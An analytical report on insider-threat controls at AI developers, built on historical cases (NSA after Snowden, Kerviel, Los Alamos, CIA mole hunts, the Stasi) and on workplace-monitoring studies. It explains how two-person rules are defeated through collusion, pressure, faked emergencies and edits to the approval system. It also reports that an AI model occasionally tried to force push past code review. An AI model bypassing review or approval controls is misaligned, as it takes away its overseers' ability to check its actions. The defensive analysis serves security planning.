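In June 2013, journalists began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reports that the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, thought too many people had access. He told Congress that the NSA had at least 1,000 systems administrators, a growing number of them contractors.

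Alexander announced a "two-man rule" under which an administrator could access or move important information only with another administrator present, and only teams of two could enter the server rooms. According to Schneier, the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Rappler reported that Alexander also promised to track what administrators did and what they took, so he did not offer the rule as a substitute for monitoring.

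The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) assesses the NSA's progress on seven of the 40 security measures it began after the leak. The auditors chose these seven because they considered them higher risk.

| Measure | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New system of tiered access for administrators | In place |
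| Count of administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not achieved |

At three of the four sites they visited, auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unlocked equipment inside the protected rooms. The audited agency followed consistent procedures when it authorised people to enter, but it had no guidance on managing keys and did too little to monitor people and equipment inside. Someone authorised to enter for one job could have reached machines unrelated to that job.

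The two-person measure that the auditors examined also covered only physical rooms. An administrator can copy files over the network without entering one, so a rule about moving information also needs a software control.

The agency had trouble even counting its privileged users. Before the leak it had tracked them in a spreadsheet kept by hand, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. It took privileged access away from some users and made them reapply. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut the number of systems administrators, but the auditors found that the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began reapplying.

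Something similar happened with the staff who could move data on removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted, so in January 2014 it made everyone reapply. It received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the old total, and counted the difference as a reduction. It then approved more and more people over the following year. Adding privileged users weakens a two-person rule, because each one is another possible thief or accomplice.

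In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures, but the auditors found that it had only partly completed some of those. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and that its layers of defence had greatly reduced the risk. The auditors agreed that it had reduced some of the risk and that no agency could eliminate all of it, but stood by their findings. After three years, an agency with a large budget, a recent disaster and a direct order from its director had not fully carried out a simple rule, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that announcing such a rule will be enough.

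### Jérôme Kerviel's explanations

Société Générale, a French bank, already had separate teams checking its traders when a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, lost the bank €4.9 billion. Kerviel was supposed to make small, low-risk profits from bets that offset each other. Instead he bet enormous sums on the direction of the market and entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to make his risk look small. By 18 January 2008 he had bet €49 billion on rising share indices. He was not a star trader, and IESE Insight notes that he had worked his way up from the back office, where banks process and check trades.

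Société Générale's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), describes the controls. A division independent of the traders recorded and checked trades. Accountants compared the traders' figures with their own, and risk staff enforced a limit of €125 million on the net position of Kerviel's desk. His fictitious trades kept most of his bets from counting toward that limit. But nobody routinely checked cancelled or changed trades, or trades with a later start date. Kerviel used such trades, cancelled them before anyone asked the other side to confirm them, and entered new ones.

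Investigators found that the controls had still raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. Staff usually asked him for an explanation, then closed the query after he lied, cancelled the suspicious trade or, on seven occasions, produced a forged email. They seldom broke the bank's procedures, which required them to deal with the anomaly but did not explicitly require them to verify his answer or tell a superior.

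Unlike the careless approvers in the example, these employees did look, but they took the word of the person they were checking. An approver at an AI developer would make the same mistake if they read an engineer's reason for copying the weights without asking the project's manager whether it was true.

Sometimes there was hardly a second person. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. Kerviel himself approved the March earnings of his main trading account, and by the end of that month he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

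The assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades belonged to the independent division and was supposed to be the first check on him, but he worked only on Kerviel's business. He entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. In February 2008, investigators had found no sign of collusion, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). By May they suspected that the assistant had knowingly helped, but they had not been able to question him and left the matter to the courts.

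Since the bank was investigating itself, it had a reason to stress Kerviel's cunning. French courts later convicted him, but he has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, quoted in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, found that the bank had not given its control staff enough resources to keep up with its traders. An AI developer that doubles its engineers but not its reviewers should expect more careless approvals.

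### Getting round the second person

Two people who conspire can defeat the rule, as The Daily Dot pointed out when the NSA announced it. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that one person's disloyalty is unrelated to the other's, but friends may share a grievance, and a spy who needs a second signature will look for someone to provide it. If a disloyal requester had a one in 20 chance of getting a disloyal approver, both would be disloyal in one pair out of 20,000, which is 50 times as often as the original figure implies.

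Choosing approvers at random from another team makes a conspiracy harder to arrange. But it requires a large pool of people who understand the work, while least privilege calls for a small one. If only 20 people can copy the weights, they probably all know each other.

Pressure from a senior colleague can defeat a two-person rule as well as a conspiracy can. A saboteur at an American defence manufacturer got the company's only backup tapes by bullying a colleague. A junior engineer whose director wants a signature by the end of the day may not dare to ask questions. The approver should therefore work outside the requester's chain of command and be able to refuse through the security team.

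Formal decisions have the same weakness. Anthropic's chief executive is one of the two people who approve its risk reports, so the second approval is a check only if the other person can refuse the chief executive without losing their job.

Emergencies create another gap, because someone may have to act alone if a service fails at 3 a.m. and the second administrator doesn't answer the phone. A thief could exploit this exception by faking or causing an emergency. An emergency override should open only the system that needs repair, expire quickly and alert the security team at once, and someone else should review it the next day. The highest security level in RAND (2024) puts security far ahead of keeping services running, so a developer at that level would sometimes have to accept a longer outage.

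The hardest person to control is the administrator of the approval system. They could invent a second approver, reduce the number of required signatures from two to one, or copy the files by a route that doesn't require approval. RAND warns that a two-person rule for security-related code is worthless if someone can force a change through or edit the files directly. Changes to the approval system should also require two people, and the record of those changes should be kept where the administrator can't edit it. Somebody will still maintain the machine that stores the record, but the company will have to trust fewer people who can act alone.

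### Where AI developers require joint approval

Anthropic has carried out its 2024 plan to make access to model weights temporary and jointly approved. According to its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, a second person must approve the access when someone requests it, and the access then expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also required a second employee to approve access to other sensitive resources, which it did not list.

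The company has similar rules for code. Some changes to the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure need additional reviews. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams are responsible for the most important parts. Partners that run Anthropic's models in their own environments must also have more than one person review code and control who approves model deployments. In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and did not disclose how many there were.

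Models now submit code changes as well as review them. Claude, Anthropic's model, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had very rarely tried to "force push" to a project's main branch, which overwrites the shared version of the code and can bypass review. Two copies of one model are not independent approvers, because a flaw or trick that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

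RAND recommends stricter rules from its third security level up. At least two people would approve every update to sensitive code, and security staff would review other sensitive actions before they took effect. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each full copy of the weights. No more than 20 people could make such copies, and nobody would have permanent access. Some experts RAND consulted thought the weights could not be secure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

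Approving someone's access is a weaker safeguard than approving each thing they do with it. An engineer who gets four hours of access to fix a fault could spend part of that time copying the weights. In January 2024, a model made by the French AI company Mistral leaked. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite reports that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee at one of them leaked it. Mistral had approved that company's access, but the approval didn't control what the employee did with the model.

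RAND proposes letting approved people work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Under one option, each researcher could take out one gigabyte of data a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, and copying a tenth would take about eight years. Several researchers working together could copy the model faster, so RAND would also limit how many accounts have such an allowance.

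### What still needs monitoring

Joint approval works best for acts that are rare, deliberate and easy to recognise, such as copying the weights, switching off a safeguard, widening someone's permissions or waiving an audit. For these, a developer should prioritise a second signature over closer monitoring of people's lives. A good approver stops a harmful act before it does damage, and the rule can cover an executive's exemptions as well as an administrator's commands.

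A two-person rule is much less useful for protecting know-how. Researchers have to read training code to do their jobs, and no second person can approve each idea those researchers remember. Google also could not practically have required a second signature every time Linwei Ding opened a technical document.

Slow sabotage can also get past an approver. An engineer or a model could make 50 small changes over several months, each of which looks reasonable to its approver. Someone has to compare the changes afterwards to find the pattern. The company also needs a record of what people do during approved access, since they may not do what they said they would.

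The approvals need monitoring too. Warning signs include a requester who keeps trying after a refusal, two people who always approve each other's requests, frequent emergency overrides, and an approver who accepts a long, complicated change in four seconds. A reviewer can find all of these in work records without reading private messages or examining anyone's finances.

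## What happened when states watched their own elites most closely?

Requiring a second signature controls a single act, such as copying a file. Governments that depended on a small elite have often gone further and watched the people themselves, at home as well as at work. The closest parallel to a frontier AI developer is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It too relied on a few scientists who were hard to replace.

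### The suspects at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. He had some of the broadest access and authority in the Manhattan Project and was one of its most closely watched members. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the testimony of John Lansdale, a senior security officer, who said his men followed Oppenheimer whenever he left the project, opened his mail and "did all sorts of nasty things."

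The army and the FBI also tapped phones and hid microphones in scientists' offices, often illegally, according to *Los Alamos Spying* (2023), a blogger's notes on the Oppenheimer biography *American Prometheus*. They bugged the phone of Jean Tatlock, Oppenheimer's former girlfriend, whom they suspected of working for Moscow. Other agents worked undercover, one of them as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to an official history from 1944 quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). The same history concluded that the project had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information.

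Historians now know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. As Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*, the phone-tapping and mail-reading caught none of them. The dates below come mostly from *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019).

| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team | Arrested in February 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Identified in June 1950 |
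| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist | Suspected by the FBI in the 1950s, known to the public from 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Known to the FBI from 1955, identified publicly decades later |

Investigators suspected Oppenheimer partly because he had been open about his past. Famous Trials' *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* describes a security questionnaire on which he admitted to having communist friends and giving money to groups linked to the party. He had also brought left-wing colleagues with him from Berkeley. In 1943 he made matters worse by giving army officers a partly invented account of a Soviet approach to protect a friend. Investigators had good reason to question him, but they went on treating him and his circle as the main danger. Almost all historians now agree that he had nothing to do with espionage, according to East Carolina University's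 *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, though they still dispute whether he ever joined the Communist Party.

Communist sympathies had some value as a clue. Fuchs had been an outspoken communist as a student in Germany, and Seborer came from a family with many ties to the party. But a great many loyal people had such sympathies too, and the investigators spent their time on the most prominent of them. They also relied on other people's checks. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that Britain clear the scientists it sent. Fuchs arrived with a British clearance.

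Surveillance did work at least once. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the historian John Earl Haynes recalls that FBI agents were following many scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory when they saw Clarence Hiskey meet a Soviet agent, Arthur Adams. The government then removed Hiskey from secret work, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. Fuchs instead passed his secrets to Harry Gold, an American whom nobody was watching, and Gold took them to Soviet officials. Following both the scientists and the officials would not have revealed a link between them unless somebody also noticed Gold.

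Fuchs's colleagues suspected nothing either. He later described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for spying, so that he could be relaxed and sincere with people he was deceiving. Anyone reading his letters to those friends would probably have seen a pleasant, hard-working physicist. Hall was only 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union, and had hardly any past to investigate.

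Army security officers wanted to deny Oppenheimer a clearance in 1943, but Groves overruled them because he thought Oppenheimer was essential to the project. Removing him would have left the laboratory without its director and all four spies still in place.

### What the 1954 hearing cost

The government kept its wartime files on Oppenheimer after the war. By the early 1950s he was advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had taken over the nuclear weapons programme, and had made powerful enemies by opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. At a hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer questioned him about friendships and conversations that officials had known about when they cleared him years earlier. Meanwhile, the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers and passed reports to the commission's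 chairman.

The three members of the hearing board agreed that he was loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one.

Many scientists concluded that giving unwelcome advice had become dangerous. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research during the war, told the board that it appeared to be trying a man for his strong opinions. The commission then published the transcript, although the board's chairman had told witnesses that the proceedings were confidential. A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists reported in June 1954 that several members of Congress's atomic energy committee objected. Two of them argued that if the record was to be public, the hearing should have been public too. The physicist Edward Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, lost many of his friends.

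FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* calls the hearing a watershed that fractured the post-war consensus on national security. But scientists kept advising the government. Isidor Rabi, one of Oppenheimer's strongest defenders, continued to chair the commission's main advisory committee until 1956. He and the physicist Hans Bethe then served on the science committee that President Eisenhower set up after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. The harm was probably that advisers became less willing to say what they thought, though nobody has measured this. The US government annulled the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, 55 years after his death.

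### Hunting for a mole at the CIA

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. According to an internal CIA history, the KGB defector Anatoliy Golitsyn brought several dozen leads about American citizens, some of whom supposedly worked for the CIA. Angleton gave the leads to a small unit on his staff, which began looking for a "mole", a spy inside the agency. The officers under suspicion had excellent access to secrets, especially those who worked against the Soviet Union.

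One of the CIA's leads was that the mole's name began with K, which was true of many innocent people in an agency with thousands of employees. Suspicion fell on Peter Karlow, a Second World War hero. The agency forced him out in 1963 although he was innocent, as The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) recounts. More than 25 years later, the CIA apologised and reportedly paid him nearly $500,000.

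The CIA's 20-year search for moles among its own staff found none. In Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, the intelligence writer David Wise estimates that the search damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers and thinks there was probably no mole to find. Congress had to pass a law, which people at the agency called the "Mole Relief Act", before the CIA could compensate some of the victims.

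The hunt lasted so long partly because its believers could treat evidence against the theory as support for it. Golitsyn had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted him, the CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, suspecting he was one of them. It later accepted that he was genuine. Eventually an officer on Angleton's own staff argued that the mole might be Angleton. Yet years earlier, Angleton had failed to recognise a real Soviet spy, his friend Kim Philby of British intelligence, with whom he regularly had lunch.

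The effect on the agency's work against the Soviet Union is harder to establish. Critics have accused Angleton of practically shutting that work down for years. *Cunning Passages Contrived Corridors*, a CIA study, includes this accusation among claims about him that are often contradictory or impossible to verify. "Shut down" is probably too strong, since Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, supplied the United States with secrets from the early 1960s into the 1980s. But officers who suspected every Soviet volunteer of being a plant must have found it harder to recruit genuine ones.

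Aldrich Ames, who did betray the CIA's Soviet sources, began spying more than ten years after Angleton left. By then many officers associated mole hunts with ruined careers, which may have made them slower to suspect a colleague.

Angleton's staff also opened Americans' mail without authorisation. A Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed this in 1975. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) describes the results, which included permanent intelligence committees in Congress and a law requiring warrants for spying on Americans.

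### Rulers who feared their own armies

Dictators also watch their officers because an army strong enough to defend the country can overthrow its ruler. In June 1937 a secret Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders of plotting with Germany, based on confessions that interrogators had obtained by torture. The secret police then pursued other officers using informers and forced denunciations. Stalin's purge eventually killed three of the army's five marshals. In 1937 and 1938 the army dismissed roughly 35,000 officers and later reinstated about a third of them. Historians have found no good evidence of the plot, and the Soviet government cleared Tukhachevsky in 1957.

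The purge was one reason the Red Army performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, but the army was also growing so fast that it would have been short of experienced officers anyway. The purge's effect on candour is easier to see. By the spring of 1941, several heads of Soviet military intelligence had been executed. Their successor, Filipp Golikov, told Stalin that spring that warnings of a German invasion were probably disinformation, and Germany invaded in June.

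Political scientists call the milder forms of such control "coup-proofing". *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave important posts to people with family or religious ties to them, built a second army to balance the first, and funded security agencies to watch both. Surveillance was only one part of this system, so its effects are hard to separate from the rest.

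In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) explains how fear of a coup can weaken an army in battle. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises, keep decisions in the capital and stop commanders from talking to each other. Each measure makes a plot harder to organise and, for much the same reasons, a war harder to fight. An AI developer that kept its research teams from talking to each other would risk a similar loss, because people who could spot a mistake might never hear about the work.

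Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s is a useful test because the ruler stayed the same while his fears changed. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) uses declassified documents to argue that Iraqi forces improved late in the war because Saddam Hussein had come to see the threats to him differently and changed how he ran the army. Iran's exhaustion by then and Iraq's large-scale use of chemical weapons could also explain the improvement.

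Coup-proofing may still be worth it to the ruler. Stalin, for example, died in office. The political scientist Erica De Bruin made the argument about Nouri al-Maliki, the Iraqi prime minister who divided and politicised his security forces before they performed poorly against the Islamic State. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarises her view that a coup is much more dangerous to a leader personally than a military defeat, and that the evidence suggests coup-proofing works.

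*The Myth of Coup-proofing* is more sceptical. Using data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, it finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time in power, but that the risk of a coup remains high however long they stay. Even on this account, the watching and dividing helped the ruler, but it harmed soldiers and citizens by weakening the army. A chief executive could be tempted to put their own security first in a similar way, since monitoring that protects the company from theft could also protect the chief executive from critics. But a company that promoted loyalty over ability would soon fall behind its competitors, a pressure that a dictator may not face.

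### The paperwork of secrecy

Purges are rare, but secrecy made work for Soviet officials every day. In *Costing secrecy*, the economic historian Mark Harrison estimated part of that burden from the files of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania. Officials had to keep track of secret documents, which created more documents. Harrison found that managing secret files accounted for about 34% of the documents that survive from 1954 to 1982, more than any other peacetime activity he could distinguish.

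The figure is a share of surviving paperwork, so it is only a rough guide to how officials spent their time. It also may not hold for the rest of the Soviet bureaucracy, because a secret police force handles far more secrets than, for example, a shoe factory. Vetting also did harm that is harder to measure. People needed KGB approval for jobs involving secret documents, and a good engineer with relatives abroad could lose a post to a worse engineer who had none.

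Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy made the Soviet regime both safer and more capable up to a point, beyond which more secrecy still made the regime safer but made the state less capable. Secrecy also hid this trade-off from the public. An AI developer can keep records with much less work, because software logs who opens a file without anyone filling in a form. But its staff still spend hours waiting for approval or working without information that a colleague could have given them.

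### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. He kept some of his most sensitive files in his own office, outside the bureau's central records. These files included allegations about politicians' private lives.

Some of this material came from investigations with a legitimate purpose. In 1942 the FBI suspected Inga Arvad, a Danish journalist, of spying for Germany. It bugged her hotel room and recorded her with John F. Kennedy, then a young naval officer. The bureau found no evidence that she was a spy, but Hoover kept the file, and Kennedy became president in 1961.

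Historians disagree about how often Hoover made explicit threats, but he seldom needed to, because politicians assumed that he had damaging information about them. Kennedy kept him in office, and Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Hoover was also useful to presidents. The Church investigation found that presidents of both parties had asked the FBI for political intelligence. After Hoover died, his secretary destroyed many of his personal files, so nobody can know everything they contained. In 1976 Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

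A developer that read its executives' messages would be collecting similar material. The security chief could use an affair or an unguarded remark about a board member as leverage over the people who set the security budget, even if it had no bearing on security. Deleting such irrelevant material, or never collecting it, would reduce this danger.

### Informers in East Germany

None of these cases allows a controlled comparison of heavy and light surveillance. The best evidence of that kind concerns ordinary residents of East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their normal jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People knew there were informers around them, but usually not who they were.

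Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether places with more Stasi informers were worse off after Germany reunified in 1990. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already different, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, while nearly every other policy came from Berlin. They also used the average number of informers per resident in the rest of each county's district to isolate the part of the county's figure that came from the district's strategy.

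They then followed East Germans in a long-running household survey, classifying them by where they lived in 1989 even if they later moved. In the average county, 0.38% of residents were informers who actively spied. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, or about 14 more informers per 10,000 residents.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
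| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, but it still appeared in survey data from 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. This timing fits the idea that damaged trust later harmed people's working lives. Lower education levels seem to explain much of the economic effect.

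The findings depend heavily on comparing counties across borders. Among all counties, trust was slightly higher where there were more informers. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi may have concentrated on places with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the harm in a simple comparison. This explanation is plausible, and their results held up when they varied the method, but the estimates still rely on the assumption that the border counties were otherwise alike.

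Logging access to model weights is very different from what the Stasi did. The Stasi could keep people out of university, block their promotion or have them arrested, and it punished their relatives as well. Its informers betrayed personal friendships, whereas staff can know in advance what an access log records. A company that secretly asked researchers to report on their friends would be closer to the Stasi's methods. Experiments in ordinary workplaces are a better guide than the Stasi to how open monitoring affects employees.

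East Germans also could not easily leave, and only about 0.1% of the population emigrated each year between 1962 and 1988. An AI researcher who resents being watched can resign, though unvested shares or the small number of similar employers may delay this. The option to resign limits how badly a company can treat its staff. It also means the harm from excessive monitoring would probably appear within months, as resignations. Staff with the best offers elsewhere would tend to leave first.

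## Does monitoring make people behave better or worse?

Most research on workplace monitoring concerns ordinary employers that want their staff to steal less and work harder. On the whole, monitoring reduces the misconduct it can detect. It does little to improve people's work in general, and it can make them behave worse in ways that nobody is measuring.

### Software that caught waiters stealing

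Waiters at American chain restaurants have a well-known way to steal. After one customer pays for a drink, the waiter moves it in the computer to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing, and keeps the money. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied what happened when 392 restaurants from five chains installed software that detects this trick and five similar ones.

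The supplier installed the software on its own team's schedule, so the restaurants that got it first were not the ones with the most theft. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare them with restaurants that were still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on old sales records, which revealed earlier thefts that managers had not known about.

The software flagged only thefts too blatant for a waiter to explain away, and these fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Weekly revenue rose far more, by $2,975 or about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. The waiters may have been stealing much more than the software flagged. They may also have worked harder at selling, because they live largely on tips and had lost their income from theft.

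Managers fired hardly anyone, partly because new waiters are expensive to train. Many simply told their staff about the monitoring software or hinted at it. Most of the improvement came from the same people behaving differently, as the published version of *Cleaning House* also concludes. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to quit, and the others got about two more hours of work a week.

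This is strong evidence that monitoring can improve conduct, because it comes from sales records rather than self-reports. An AI developer could also copy two features of the software. It looked for specific acts instead of suspicious people, and its designers preferred missing a theft to accusing an honest waiter.

### Curtains in a Chinese factory

The best evidence that people work better unobserved comes from a Chinese factory that assembled mobile phones and data cards. In a study published in 2012, Bernstein placed undergraduates on the production lines as ordinary workers, without telling their colleagues who they were. Colleagues showed the students faster ways to do a job but warned them not to use those methods when a manager was near, and output fell when managers were watching.

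The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had little to gain from hiding their improvements. But they expected to get in trouble for breaking the official procedure, and hiding an improvement took less time than explaining it to an engineer. The records also became unreliable. One worker wrote the target figure on the line's output board every hour without checking the real count on the screen.

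Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible. Then a worker said the workers would be much more productive with curtains around them, and he tested her idea instead. He put curtains around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared them with the other 14 lines for five months.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
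| Lines with curtains, day shift | 220 | 233 |
| Lines with curtains, night shift | 212 | 247 |
| Other lines, both shifts | 219 | 218 |

The night shift improved the most, even though it believed the curtains were there for the day shift. This makes it less likely that workers tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment. But only two lines were behind curtains, so luck could still account for part of the gain.

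The curtains kept managers from watching workers try things out, but computers still recorded each line's output, and engineers still followed the figures from their desks. An AI developer could similarly log every use of the model weights without monitoring researchers' drafts and unfinished experiments.

### Distrust and lost responsibility

Control can also offend people. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired laboratory participants as worker and boss. The worker received 120 points and decided how many to give the boss, who received two points for each one given. The boss could first set a low minimum or leave the worker free to choose. Most workers gave less when the boss set a minimum, and many said they had taken it as a sign of distrust. Under the lowest minimum tested, workers gave about half as much as those left free.

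Later experiments in different countries have produced mixed evidence on whether the loss of motivation outweighs the benefits of control (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020). The boss's minimum was a restriction, not a form of monitoring, so the original experiment is as much a reason for caution about access limits and compulsory approvals as about reading logs. A two-person rule should offend less than the minimum did, because it applies to everyone.

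Monitoring can cause resentment that affects behavior the employer isn't monitoring. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Quality improved only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but unmonitored punctuality got substantially worse whether the penalties were harsh or not. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring their work made no difference to that. The researchers concluded that the students were retaliating because they felt distrusted.

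Chase Thiel and his colleagues go further and argue that monitoring can weaken people's consciences. They found in two studies that monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by stealing equipment, deliberately working slowly or cheating on a test, according to a summary reproduced in Downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. They think that people who know they are being monitored feel less responsible for their own conduct, usually without realising it, and so do things they would otherwise consider wrong.

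The first study was a survey of just over 100 American employees. It can't show that monitoring caused rule-breaking, because companies may install monitoring where staff already break a lot of rules. The second, an experiment with 200 people, is better evidence of cause, though cheating in an experiment risks much less than stealing from an employer. The effect also seems to depend on how the company treats people in general. *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, the researchers' own article reposted by EQ Consultants, says that employees who feel fairly treated are less likely to lose their sense of responsibility.

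These results are compatible with the fall in restaurant theft. The restaurant software detected the kind of misconduct that waiters were tempted to commit. Someone who knows that their employer tracks their screen, but sees many ways to break the rules unnoticed, has less reason to fear being caught and may still feel less responsible.

People also differ in what keeps them honest. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and other researchers ran an experiment in call centres that raised money for charities, where some workers reported donations nobody had promised. When audits became more likely, only some workers made fewer false reports. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* explains, some people cheat whenever they would gain from it, while others hold back out of goodwill toward their employer, and strict monitoring may erode that goodwill. This is a serious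 problem for a frontier developer, because if only one or two of its 100 most privileged staff would ever betray it, nearly everyone it monitors closely will be someone who was already honest out of goodwill.

### Average effects on stress, work and misconduct

In their meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled the results of studies covering 70 samples of people to calculate how strongly electronic monitoring correlated with four outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

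| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff and the correlation with stress was 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Siegel and colleagues point out that even a small effect can add up when someone is monitored for hours a day over many years.

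The figure for misconduct deserves less weight than the restaurants' sales records. It is based on what employees reported about themselves or their co-workers, and it includes minor offences such as browsing the internet at work. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so in most of the others, bad behaviour could have led to the monitoring rather than resulted from it.

The result for performance is more solid. The final version of a meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues, with 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The 2020 version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, had used 73 samples and found a small gain in how well people did their main tasks. Some jobs that are easy to measure are exceptions. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found in two studies of call centres that employees did their tasks better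 where supervisors monitored them more often.

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current AI systems that can read and score everything an office worker writes. Such software could reduce the harm from monitoring because no person has to read the messages, or increase it because the software reads all of them.

### What makes the effects better or worse

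Ravid and colleagues grouped their studies by the reason employers gave for monitoring. The table shows correlations from their 2020 analysis, with an asterisk marking those unlikely to be due to chance.

| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance or preventing losses | −0.20* | 0.05 | 0.15* |
| Training and development | 0.20 | Too few studies | No studies |
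| Administration or safety | 0.05* | 0.16* | 0.16 |
| None given | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.19* |

Some of these figures come from only three samples, and Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences between purposes. Still, an AI developer could describe a log of access to the weights either as a way to catch thieves or as a way to protect people from what a stolen model might do. Staff would probably accept the second description more readily, but only if it was true. They would stop believing it as soon as a manager used the log in a pay review, so the security team should keep its records away from managers who set pay and promotions.

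The students who sorted coins improved their work only when mistakes carried a large penalty, and a mild reprimand is unlikely to deter anyone from stealing a model. But Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* reports that monitoring does more harm when employers use it to punish. A developer can reserve severe penalties for theft and sabotage, and give clearer instructions to an engineer who opens the wrong folder.

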